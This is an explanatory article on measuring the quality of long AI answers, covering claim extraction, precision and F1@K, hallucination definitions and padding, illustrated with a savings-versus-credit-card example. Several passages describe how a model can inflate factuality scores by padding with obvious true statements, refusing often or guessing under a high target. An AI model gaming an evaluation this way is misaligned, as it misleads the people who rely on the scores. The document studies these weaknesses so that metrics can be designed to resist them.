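# Measuring reasoning quality in long AI answers: padding, logical errors and misleading claims

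## Three kinds of fault in a long answer

Artificial-intelligence researchers who evaluate long answers study how far people can rely on the extended text that language models produce. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in a request and writes text in reply. When the right reply is one word or one number, anyone can check it against an answer key. A reply of six hundred words about a mortgage or a course of treatment is harder to judge because it mixes facts, arguments, advice and repetition. Some of it may be wrong, and the errors may or may not affect what the reader does next. Researchers therefore divide such an answer into parts and judge those.

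Evaluators usually split an answer into *claims*, single statements that can each be checked separately. "The account pays 4% and charges for early withdrawal" contains two claims. A *reasoning step* is a part of an argument that draws a conclusion from what came before, such as "so taking the money out will cost about £49". Steps appear both in the answer and in the visible working that many models write before it. A sentence can be both a claim and a step, in which case it may be untrue, may not follow from what came before, or both.

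Whoever assigns the labels is the *grader*, either a person or another language model. Two basic scores come out of the grader's work:

factual precision = claims that the evidence supports ÷ all claims in the answer

factual recall = needed facts that the answer contains ÷ all facts it should contain

An answer with only one sentence, if true, has a precision of 100% but may have a recall near zero. To compute precision, a grader needs only the answer and some evidence to check it against. Computing recall also requires a list of what a good answer would include, and people can disagree about that list.

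They disagree about labels too, which is why studies report *kappa*, the agreement between two graders beyond what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is far more common than the other. Suppose two graders each mark 90 of 100 claims true and 10 false, and they agree on 90 of the 100. If they had labeled at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is only 0.44.

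A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the graders were careless. Reiter's *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* describes a basketball report that said a team's "frontcourt" did most of the damage. Readers disagreed about whether this was accurate because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others took it to mean two. Graders also disagree about reasoning steps. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of methods for judging such steps, reports that one group of researchers marked the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step, while another group marked it as unnecessary.

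### How each fault can occur alone

*Padding* is text that is true or empty and that the reader could lose without losing anything needed: repetition, filler, matter off the point. A *logical error* is a reasoning step whose conclusion does not follow from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. A *materially misleading claim* is a statement or omission likely to give a reasonable reader a false belief that could change a decision. ("Material" is a lawyer's word for facts that matter to a choice.)

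Padding by itself wastes the reader's time. A paragraph on the history of savings accounts can be accurate, contain no argument and change none of the reader's decisions. Arguments can contain padding too. The survey distinguishes a step's coherence (whether earlier steps supply what it needs) from its utility (whether it helps to reach the right answer), so a step can be coherent but useless.

A long answer can reach a correct result through a logical error. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. The error does no harm to a reader who wants only the value, but the same method turns 16/62 into 1/2, about double the true figure. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, treats the validity of the steps as separate from the correctness of the final answer, because checking only the answer cannot distinguish a system that reliably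 builds correct steps from one that exploits a shortcut.

A claim can mislead without any error in logic, for example when a valid argument starts from a false premise. True statements can also mislead. Reiter takes an example from earlier work by Thomson and colleagues, a match report in which one player led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Each statement passes a fact-check, yet most readers come away believing that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. Omissions are harder still to catch by checking claims, because there is no claim to check.

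The three faults do not cover false details that change nothing. Such a detail is not padding, which is true or empty, nor is it a logical error, and it is not material enough to count as a misleading claim. In Reiter's medical example, a consultation summary that falsely says the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong care, while the same false statement about the patient's wife probably would not. Both are factual errors and add equally to a count of false claims.

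### What "hallucination" refers to

Many published scores are called "hallucination rates", but "hallucination" has no settled meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model reads a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who works on factual questions might not, because it is true.

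Both meanings of "hallucination" are in use. Vectara, which runs a public ranking of models, has each model summarise an article and uses a detection program to score the summary between 0 and 1. Anything under 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The program checks the summary against the article rather than against real-world facts. *HAD* (2025) combines the two meanings, covering credible-looking output that is either factually wrong or unfaithful to the context, and divides hallucinations into 11 categories.

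Other definitions of hallucination are broader. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, include any statement without qualifying language that an expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified, so a true statement with an inadequate source can count. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds reasoning errors and failures to follow instructions. Some of its tests forbid commas or particular words, and its hallucination rate is 100 minus the score, so a stray comma in an otherwise correct answer can raise the rate. Reiter would count anything that leads the reader to believe something untrue, whether or not it is literally false. This is the closest to the misleading claim as defined above, but it doesn't require that the claim could affect a decision.

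Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to restrict "hallucination" to confident wrong answers, excluding cases where the model expresses doubt. They examined 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In a survey of 24 first authors, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work.

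The distinction changes the measured hallucination rate considerably. Kim and colleagues asked two small models trivia questions, repeating each question in different wordings and settings. Of the questions a model first got wrong, 98% counted as hallucinations under their definition. When they added to these variations one instruction inviting the model to say that it did not know, the share fell to 68%, although the models themselves had not changed. For the remaining questions, the model now expressed doubt at least once and never gave the right answer, so they did not count as hallucinations. The labels were also stable, since about ten rewordings gave nearly the same labels as thirty (kappa around 0.8).

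Published hallucination rates for the same model can differ widely. Wu and colleagues report a rate of 13.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded. On HalluHard, a test built from three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, the model's rate was about 30% with web search and about 60% without, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. The two tests use different questions as well as different definitions, so nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the gap comes from the definitions.

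Even with an agreed definition, a hallucination rate depends on the total used to calculate it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and answers the other 10 wrongly therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model with 10 right, 45 wrong and 45 refusals has a rate of 50%. This is a reasonable measure of guessing, but a reader who mistakes it for the share of all responses that are wrong will conclude that the first model gives more wrong answers than the second. On the current table, the small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, while the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, is not among the lowest three.

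OpenAI put two measures on one axis labeled "hallucination rate" in a chart for its GPT-5 models. One is the share of claims that are incorrect, and the other is an *answer-level rate*, the share of answers with at least one major incorrect claim. Two older models in the chart rank differently depending on the measure. o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o by claims (12.7% against 12.9% incorrect) but worse by answers (22.0% against 20.6%). The differences are small, but a buyer comparing the two models could quote either pair of numbers as "hallucination rates".

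### The savings example

In a hypothetical case, a user has £5,000 in a savings account that pays 4% a year and matures in six months, and owes £5,000 on a credit card at 24%. Withdrawing the savings early costs 90 days' interest. The user asks whether to withdraw the money and clear the card now or wait for the account to mature.

Assuming simple interest and a card balance that would otherwise stay the same, repaying now saves the user £600 in card interest. The user loses £100 in savings interest and pays a £49 penalty, so the net gain is £600 − £100 − £49 = £451.

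Two invented answers, A and B, each contain 20 claims:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims the user needs | 11 | 12 |
| True claims that are padding | 6 | 5 |
| False details | 1 | 3 |
| Invalid inferences | 1 | 0 |
| False decisive claims | 1 | 0 |
| Factual precision | 17 ÷ 20 = 85% | 17 ÷ 20 = 85% |
| Advice | Wait | Repay now |

The false detail in A is the year the bank was founded. The invalid inference is that the bank's savings rates must be below average because it charges for early withdrawal. This is an aside, and nothing else in A depends on it. The conclusion is also false, so it counts against precision. If it had been true, precision would have risen to 90%, but the reasoning would have been just as bad.

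The decisive error in Answer A is giving the penalty as £700 instead of £49. Its advice to wait follows logically from that figure, because with a £700 penalty, repaying now would leave the user £200 worse off. A grader who looked only for logical errors would flag the harmless aside about savings rates and miss the wrong penalty, which costs the user £451. Answer B gets three background facts about the bank wrong, but a user who follows its advice still does well.

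Precision is 85% for both answers, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. Counting answers with any false claim doesn't help either, because both contain at least one. Both therefore hallucinate under the definition of Liu and colleagues, which requires only a single false claim. If someone corrects the founding year in A, its precision rises to 90%, above B's, but its advice still costs £451. A developer who trains or selects models on precision has no reason to fix the penalty before the founding year, and dates are often easier to fix.

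Some measures do separate the pair. OpenAI's second measure would if the grader treats the £700 as a major error and the details in B as minor ones. Artificial Analysis's version of a test of legal work could also separate them, because it gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other criterion. Both measures require someone to decide which errors are major or material, and that judgement is most of the difficulty.

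Grading only the final advice would also favour B, but it would give full marks to an answer that recommended repayment because "debt is always bad". That argument would lead to the wrong advice for a user whose penalty really is £700.

A useful metric must therefore keep the kinds of error separate for as long as possible. The grader first splits the answer into claims and reasoning steps, then checks the claims against evidence and the steps against their premises. Next, the grader labels the true claims that are padding, the steps that do not follow, and the statements or omissions that could mislead the reader about the decision. Severity weights, the penalty points given to each error for the harm it can do, come after the labels, because without labels the founding year and the £700 look the same. Before sharing the scores, the builder tests the graders, for instance by having a second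 one label the same answers and computing kappa. The report then gives each result separately. Answer A has 30% padding, one logical error and one materially misleading claim. Answer B has 25% padding, no logical errors and no materially misleading claims, with the false details on a separate line.

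## Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one

Extracting small claims and verifying them one at a time has become the standard way to evaluate long answers, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). The method grew out of three metrics: FActScore (2023), SAFE (2024) and VeriScore (2024). Later researchers have used newer models and different search tools but kept most of the steps and the formulas.

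### From an answer to a list of labels

A language model first reads the answer and lists its claims. Suppose a reply to the savings question contains this passage: "The account charges 90 days' interest if you withdraw early. On your balance it comes to about £49, so clear the card now. You'll sleep better." The list might include the 90-day rule, the £49 estimate, the advice to clear the card and the remark about sleep. *FActScore* (2023) calls these items "atomic facts". *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, defines them as short statements that each contain a single piece of information. Larger units are harder to grade because a half-true sentence would need a label such as "partly supported", and graders disagree about where partial support begins.

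Each claim then has to make sense by itself, since the grader will usually see it without the rest of the answer. A grader can't check "it comes to about £49" without knowing what "it" refers to, so the claim has to become something like "Withdrawing £5,000 early from the user's savings account costs about £49". Researchers call this rewriting *decontextualisation*. VeriScore's definition of a claim includes this requirement: a claim must describe a single event or state "with all necessary modifiers", such as a time, a place or a relative clause. That wording comes from *VeriFastScore* (2025), which presents a faster replacement trained on claims that VeriScore had extracted and labelled. The replacement has presumably learned some of VeriScore's mistakes too.

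The next step is to drop claims that nobody can check. FActScore and SAFE are designed to verify every claim, which works tolerably for biographies. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue that most long answers also contain advice, opinion and encouragement, which no source could prove true or false. VeriScore therefore keeps only verifiable claims, so it would drop the remark about sleep and probably the advice too. People who compared the claims each method extracted from eight kinds of long text found VeriScore's more sensible.

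Then the program looks for evidence. FActScore uses a fixed source such as Wikipedia. SAFE has a model write five Google queries for the claim, reading the results of each before it writes the next, and then decide. VeriScore sends the claim itself to a search engine. Fan and colleagues built a grader that searches up to five times, stops once it has enough evidence, and can open web pages and PDFs in full.

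Finally, a model labels each claim "supported" or "not supported". "Not supported" covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims for which the search found nothing useful.

| Method | Claims it checks | Evidence | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FActScore* | All | A fixed source such as Wikipedia | Precision |
| SAFE | All | Google search snippets | F1@K |
| VeriScore | Verifiable ones | Web search results | F1, with K set for each domain |
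| Fan and colleagues | Ones with a citation | Full text of web pages and PDFs | Share of claims that fail |

The labels rest on assumptions that a builder should know about. *OpenFActScore* lists three behind the original FActScore: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. The "frontcourt" example in the first section breaks the first assumption. The savings example breaks the second, since the founding year counts as much as the £700 penalty. (Metrics built around vital claims give up this assumption.)

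### Precision, recall and the target number

Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer and T the number of all claims extracted from it. Precision is

P = S ÷ T

FActScore is the average of P over only the questions a model answers. As *FActScore* acknowledges, a model can therefore raise its score by refusing often or by stating fewer facts. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models questions that were based on Wikipedia pages and asked for long answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, refused 22.7% of them, while GPT-4o refused 0.1%. An average that left out refusals would score Llama-3.1-8B on about three-quarters of the questions and GPT-4o on nearly all of them.

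To penalise short answers, a metric needs some form of recall. For open questions nobody has the list of needed facts that recall normally requires, so SAFE replaces it with a target number, K:

R = min(1, S ÷ K)

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), so it is low whenever either is low. R depends only on how many supported claims the answer has, so any K supported claims give full recall, even if they leave out the ones the user needs.

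Answers A and B both have S = 17 and T = 20, so P is 0.85 for each. With K = 15, both pass the target and R is 1, which gives F1@15 = 1.70 ÷ 1.85 = 92%. With K = 20, R is 17 ÷ 20 = 0.85, and F1@20 is also 85%. The two answers get the same score as each other for any K, because the formula uses only S, T and K.

K does matter when answers differ in length. Suppose an editor deletes the five padding claims and the three false details from answer B. The edited answer still has the right advice and 12 true claims, all of which the user needs.

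| Target | Answer A | Answer B | B after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 12 | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| K = 15 | 92% | 92% | 89% |
| K = 20 | 85% | 85% | 75% |

With a target of 15 or 20, the edited answer scores below answer A, whose advice costs the user £451.

The target also determines when guessing raises the expected score. For an answer that has not yet reached K, the formula simplifies to F1@K = 2S ÷ (T + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true is more than half the current F1. With K = 20, that threshold is 42.5% for answer A. A claim with a 50% chance of being true would raise the score to 87.8% if true and lower it to 82.9% if false, for an average of 85.4%. With K = 15, the answer has already passed the target, and an extra claim needs about an 85% chance of being true to be worth adding. Training a model on F1@K with a high target therefore rewards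 it for guessing.

Published values of K, the target number of supported claims, vary widely. In an earlier version of *HalluLens* (Bang et al., 2025), GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 on LongFact, SAFE's question set, with K = 64 but 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. The F1@K formula implies that GPT-4 Turbo's answers contained roughly 93 supported claims each and Haiku's roughly 39, though these are estimates because the published scores are averages. LongFact encourages long answers, and *FactAlign* (2024), which used K = 100, followed SAFE in adding a request to every prompt for as many details and examples as possible. A target of 100 facts would be too high for most questions about a savings account.

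VeriScore takes K from the data. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which ran VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model, sets K to the median number of supported claims across all models' answers in a domain. A separate K for each domain is more sensible than one number for every subject, but about half the answers automatically get full recall because they reach the median. K also depends on which models are compared. If several wordy models are added, the median rises and the shorter answers lose points even though their text is unchanged.

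Even a moderate target can reorder a ranking. In tests by Bang and colleagues with K = 32, Claude 3 Haiku ranked second of the 13 models by precision but fifth by F1. Its average recall was 59.0% and its average precision was 65.2%. The harmonic mean of these averages is 61.9%, but the published F1 is 58.5%. Bang and colleagues probably calculated F1 for each answer before averaging, which generally gives a different result from combining the averages. A report should state which method it used.

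### Errors that the method introduces

S and T both depend on how the extractor splits the text. If it puts answer B's three false details into one claim ("The bank, founded in such a year, has so many branches and so many customers"), T falls from 20 to 18 and precision rises from 85% to 94%. If it cuts each of answer A's six padding claims in two, S becomes 23, T becomes 26 and precision rises to 88%, although neither answer has improved. Splitting too finely can also change the meaning. "The account charges 90 days' interest if the user withdraws early" is true, but it becomes false without the condition, which VeriScore's rule about modifiers should preserve. The practical precaution is to use the same extractor and instructions for every answer in a comparison, and to publish T beside P.

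Pronouns cause a different kind of error. Suppose an answer describes the savings account and the credit card and then says "It charges 24%", meaning the card. If the extractor takes "it" to be the savings account, a true statement becomes a false claim and the model wrongly loses a point. The opposite can happen when a sentence is ambiguous and the extractor picks the true reading. The grader then approves a claim that many readers didn't take from the text.

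A claim in computer code can depend on the rest of the answer. For example, a program may call a function that the same answer defined a few lines earlier. Fan and colleagues considered checking such calls one by one, but found that a web search could return "not found" for a function that worked, so they decided to have the grader read each coding answer whole.

Other true claims fail the check because the grader doesn't see the evidence. SAFE's search tool returns short snippets, while the supporting passage may be in a table or footnote further down the page. A vague snippet can also make a false claim look supported. To test their own grader, which reads full texts, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the cited source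 supported the claim. The new grader matched their consensus on 87.9% of claims, and SAFE matched it on 81.8%. Reading full texts seems to help, although the difference is only about seven claims in this small sample.

*FactAlign* offers some evidence in the other direction. It replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia search to save money, and reports that this had very little effect on the results. The number of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's, but the number of unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82. An error rate depends on the unsupported claims, and a correlation between totals cannot show that the two versions rejected the same claims. LongFact's subjects also tend to be well documented, so switching to Wikipedia may affect the results more for less documented subjects.

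Web search may not find a page that answers a personal question. No website gives the £49 penalty for this user's early withdrawal, so a grader has to calculate it from the account's terms. Suppose answer B gives the correct £49 and a grader relying on web search marks it as unsupported. B's precision falls to 16 ÷ 20 = 80%, while answer A stays at 85% because its £700 was already counted as unsupported. Filtering out unverifiable claims doesn't solve this. If the extractor drops the penalty from both answers, A scores 17 ÷ 19 = 89%, B scores 16 ÷ 19 = 84%, and A's worst error is no longer recorded. A builder who expects questions like this one should give the grader the user's documents and a calculator, and should keep a list of the claims that the filter removed.

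Checking claims one by one can also miss bad inferences. From answer A's aside about savings rates, an extractor will probably return "The bank's savings rates are below average" and leave out the reason. The grader then catches the bad argument only because its conclusion happens to be false. In their comparison of existing tests, Wu and colleagues mark FActScore as covering errors of knowledge but not of reasoning.

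### True facts that add up to a false whole

A metric of this kind adds up the labels of separate claims, so it gives the same score to the same claims in any order. Readers do not treat order so lightly. Consider two notes about a patient:

- "The patient started the antibiotic. The patient developed a rash."
- "The patient developed a rash. The patient started the antibiotic."

Both notes contain the same two claims, so if the claims are true, both have a precision of 100%. But the first note suggests that the drug caused the rash. If the rash came first, a doctor who reads it may record an allergy that the patient does not have and avoid a useful drug for years.

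Facts about different people or things can merge in the same way. If one economist called John Smith advised a central bank and another wrote a textbook, a biography that credits one man with both is wrong. Yet searches for "John Smith advised a central bank" and "John Smith wrote a textbook" both find support. Decontextualisation does not help much here, because both men share the full name it would add to each claim. The assumption that the source's contents do not overlap fails in this case.

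In the match report that seemed to put Isaiah Thomas on the Grizzlies' team, the result of the check depends on how the extractor rewrites the text. Most people would read it as "Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points for the Grizzlies", and a claim written that way fails the check. A more literal extractor produces "Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points", which is more faithful to the wording but passes, so the error is missed.

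One remedy is to have the extractor write out the relations that the text implies as separate claims, such as "the rash followed the antibiotic", "the adviser and the textbook author are the same man" or "Thomas played for the Grizzlies". The grader can then check these like any others. This adds claims, which changes T and the precision of every answer. It also requires judging what readers would infer, and graders will agree on that less often than on a date or a price. A remedy that takes less work is to have the grader reread the whole answer after checking the separate claims, and report any false overall impression on a separate line so that it does not alter P.

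### How often models err under such checks

On well-documented subjects, recent models make few errors that this method can find. Fan and colleagues cite an error rate of about 1% on LongFact for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, even without web access. They built HalluHard because a test this easy no longer shows which of two good models is better.

HalluHard starts from 950 seed questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question asks whether a court may hear testimony that a defendant had planned to be 1,000 miles away. Half the research questions come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations, which a model has probably read little about, and half come from papers with more than 1,000. After the model answers, a second model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, and then another. Each question includes an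 instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

Outside programming, the grader checks whether the source cited for each claim exists, with the details given, and whether it supports what the answer attributes to it. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. It cited a real paper, but that paper says the answers to SimpleQA's questions should not change over time.

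The table gives the percentage of claims that failed, except in the programming column, which gives the percentage of answers with at least one invented package, import or function call. The last column is the average of the first three.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Published average | Without programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 | 71.5 |
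| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 | 45.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 | 72.0 |

The published average mixes per-claim and per-answer rates. With web search, Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5.2 by 8 points on that average but by 15 on per-claim rates alone. Newer models have replaced all those in the table, so the results are better evidence of how hard the test is than of how current models perform.

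A claim can be correct and still fail because the model cited the wrong source, so a failure rate of 84% does not mean that 84% of the claims were untrue. Without web search, a model has to recall both the fact and the reference from training, which is hard for a paper with only ten citations. This difficulty, along with the obscurity of the subjects, probably explains much of the gap between 1% on LongFact and 60% or more here. A wrong source is still a serious error for a lawyer or doctor who intends to rely on the citation.

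Web search prevents most faulty references. In the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% when it could search, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. Even with search, the cited source failed to support 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Opus cited encyclopedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited papers more often, so part of Opus's lead may come from choosing sources that are easier for a model to read.

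A single-turn test would miss how failure rates change over a conversation. In the domains that require citations, the rates rose as the conversations went on, and between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a first answer turned up again later. The models could see their earlier answers and seem to have built on them. In programming, the rate fell, probably because the conversations moved from broad requests to small repairs that left the models less room to make things up.

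More reasoning did not reliably lower the failure rate. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with reasoning switched off and 25.7% at the highest setting, but it did worse at the medium setting than at the low one (33.5% against 28.8%). Opus 4.5's failure rate stayed near 45% at all three settings tested, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. Longer answers with more citations give a model more chances to make errors.

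HalluHard has no recall term. To limit the cost, the grader checks five randomly chosen claims from each answer. Fan and colleagues argue that this also keeps models comparable when some write less than others. Checking a fixed number of claims does stop a long answer from outweighing a short one in the total. But those claims will on average be as accurate as the whole answer, so a model can still lower its failure rate by sticking to safe and obvious statements.

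## Measuring padding and testing whether it is harmless

To catch a model that pads its answers with safe, obvious statements, a grader needs a rule for deciding which true statements the reader doesn't need.

The *deletion test* is a simple rule for identifying padding. The grader removes a passage and asks whether the reader has lost an answer, a reason or a needed warning. If not, the passage was padding. In the savings example, a history of savings accounts would be padding. The reader would miss the advice to repay the card (the answer), the £600 of card interest (a reason) and the reminder that repaying leaves nothing for emergencies (a warning).

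The grader should check the facts first, so that false details are not counted as padding. The grader then removes passages one at a time, leaving out each one that proves unnecessary while testing the next. For example, if an answer gives the £49 penalty twice, either mention can be removed, but not both. A grader who put the first mention back before testing the second would label both as padding.

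Graders who have read the full answer may unknowingly fill in a missing reason from memory. A stricter version of the test gives the shortened answer to someone who hasn't seen the original and asks them what to do, why, and what could go wrong. If their replies match those of someone who read the full answer, they didn't need the removed passage.

*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) instead defines a response as verbose if fewer words could carry the same meaning. A tightly written history of savings accounts isn't verbose by that rule, since no shorter text contains the same facts, but it fails the deletion test because the user has no use for them. A rambling explanation of the penalty is verbose, but the reader would lose a reason if the whole passage were deleted. To catch that kind of wordiness, a grader has to delete phrases rather than sentences.

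### Hard cases

A caveat is worth keeping if it could change the decision. Repaying the card now gains the user £500 before the penalty, so it is the better choice as long as the penalty is below £500. The answer can therefore omit a caveat that the £49 penalty might be a few pounds out. It still needs to mention that some accounts forbid early withdrawal, because the user may not be able to follow the advice.

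Whether a definition is padding depends on the reader. The user in the example already talks about the account "maturing", so explaining the word is padding. For someone who has never held such an account, the same explanation is part of the reason for the advice. A grader should therefore write down who the reader is before deleting anything. Otherwise two graders may disagree because they have different readers in mind, and kappa will be low for a reason unrelated to the answer.

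A second check of a sum is padding if it only repeats the first. Subtracting £100 and £49 from £600 again adds nothing. But the answer could also compare where the user ends up. Waiting leaves £5,100 in savings against a debt of £5,600, a shortfall of £500. Repaying now leaves a shortfall of £49, ignoring the interest on that small remainder. The difference is again £451, and the agreement gives the reader a reason to trust the figure. A check can also expose a mistake. If answer A had worked out 90 days' interest on £5,000 at 4%, the reader would have seen that the penalty could not be £700. (Redundant steps in a model's working are a separate matter, since they may help the model even if no reader needs them.)

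A repeated warning is padding for someone who reads every word, but many people skip to the instructions and would miss a warning that appears only at the top. A grader can accept the repeat if it is next to the action it concerns and the answer is long enough for people to skip parts of it. A third repetition in the closing paragraph rarely meets both conditions.

Some hedges carry no information, such as "results may vary" or "everyone's circumstances are different". They resemble warnings, but the reader can't tell which claim to doubt or what to do about it. Hedges as a group could still be useful if models used them mainly when they were wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged more often in wrong answers (24.7%) than in correct ones (11.1%), but about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%.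 A standard measure of how well hedging separated wrong answers from correct ones was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A hedge passes the deletion test when it names its condition, as in "this assumes that your 4% rate is fixed". Models seldom wrote such hedges in *Wrong with Confidence*, which included questions that lacked necessary context. Of 471 attempts to answer those questions, 27 stated an assumption or pointed out what was missing, and 52.0% were wrong.

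### What padding does to precision

Answer A contains six true claims that are padding. Without them, its precision falls from 17 ÷ 20 (85%) to 11 ÷ 14 (79%). Answer B has five such claims, and without them its precision falls from 85% to 12 ÷ 15 (80%). Each answer still has the same three errors, but they now make up a larger share of its claims.

Enough padding can raise an answer's precision to almost any level. An answer with E errors reaches a target precision of t when it contains E ÷ (1 − t) claims in total. Answer A has three false claims, so it needs 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 claims to reach 95%. Adding 46 true but useless statements to its 14 claims that are not padding would bring it to 60, and the user would still lose £451 by following the advice.

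The number of errors stays at three however much padding a model adds, so a report should give this number next to the percentage. The number can't replace the percentage, because a long answer full of useful facts will usually contain more errors than a short one.

### Removing repeated, trivial and irrelevant claims

Another remedy is to remove the padding before computing precision. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter between extracting claims and checking them. The filter is meant to keep only informative claims that do not repeat one another.

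Core gives each extracted claim a weight w and then chooses which claims to keep. Writing x = 1 for a claim it keeps and x = 0 for one it drops, it looks for the choice that maximises

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

under two conditions. No claim that it keeps may imply another that it keeps, which removes repetition and paraphrase. And at least a set share of the kept claims must follow from the sentences they came from, which guards against mistakes by the extractor.

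The weights measure how surprising a claim is. For each subject, someone first lists statements that are almost bound to be true. For biographies these include "this person exists" and "this person breathes". The weight of a claim is then

w = −log P(claim, given an obvious statement)

A trained model estimates the probability. Core uses the obvious statement that makes the claim most likely, which gives the claim its lowest weight. In an invented example, "the bank has customers" might have a probability of 0.99 once the reader knows that the bank exists, for a weight of 0.01. "The penalty is 90 days' interest" might have a probability of 0.05 and a weight of 3.0. Core also leaves out any claim that directly follows from an obvious statement. The weights only affect which claims Core keeps. Precision is then calculated as usual, as the share of those claims that the evidence supports.

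The filter also stops a model from earning credit by asserting every possibility. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a text stating that a coin lands both heads and tails. An extractor may split this into two claims, one of which must be true, which gives a precision of 50%. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the score is 0.

To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues trained two small models, Mistral-7B and the much older GPT-2, to write bad biographies. One version of each model stated the obvious and the other repeated easy facts. The table shows the average precision under FActScore, the claim-checking method from the previous section, with and without Core.

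| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2's output scores 28 points higher than an ordinary Mistral biography, though it conveys almost nothing. With Core, the ordinary biographies lose only about four points and score well above GPT-2's output. GPT-2 gained little from repetition, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact before repeating it can help.

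In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies, then added sentences from the padding models. With enough padding, the corrupted texts scored higher on FActScore than the clean ones, but they never did with Core.

Core can lower the precision of normal answers more in other subjects. On medical questions, with SAFE as the underlying checker, it reduced the precision of ordinary Mistral answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Some of that drop may come from removing real padding, and some from wrongly removing useful advice as obvious. For example, a patient may need to be told "See a doctor if the pain gets worse," even though it is unsurprising.

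The filter also keeps accurate but irrelevant facts. Suppose that two of answer A's padding claims are repeats, one is obvious and three describe the bank's branches. Core would drop the repeats and the obvious claim but keep the branch facts, because nobody could have guessed them. A's precision would be 14 ÷ 17 = 82%, still above the 79% it would score without any padding.

A grader needs a relevance filter to remove the branch facts. SAFE has one, and Core has an optional one that gives zero weight to claims from irrelevant sentences. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that such a filter is unnecessary. They saw no completely irrelevant statements in their models' answers, and they cite Song and colleagues' finding that the filter wrongly removes relevant facts. But they asked their models for biographies, and almost any fact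 about a person is relevant to a biography. An answer about whether to repay a credit card can much more easily include irrelevant facts.

A relevance filter removes irrelevant errors as well as irrelevant true statements, so it changes the savings example in a way a builder might not expect.

| Claims counted | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 17 ÷ 20 = 85% | 17 ÷ 20 = 85% |
| Without true padding | 11 ÷ 14 = 79% | 12 ÷ 15 = 80% |
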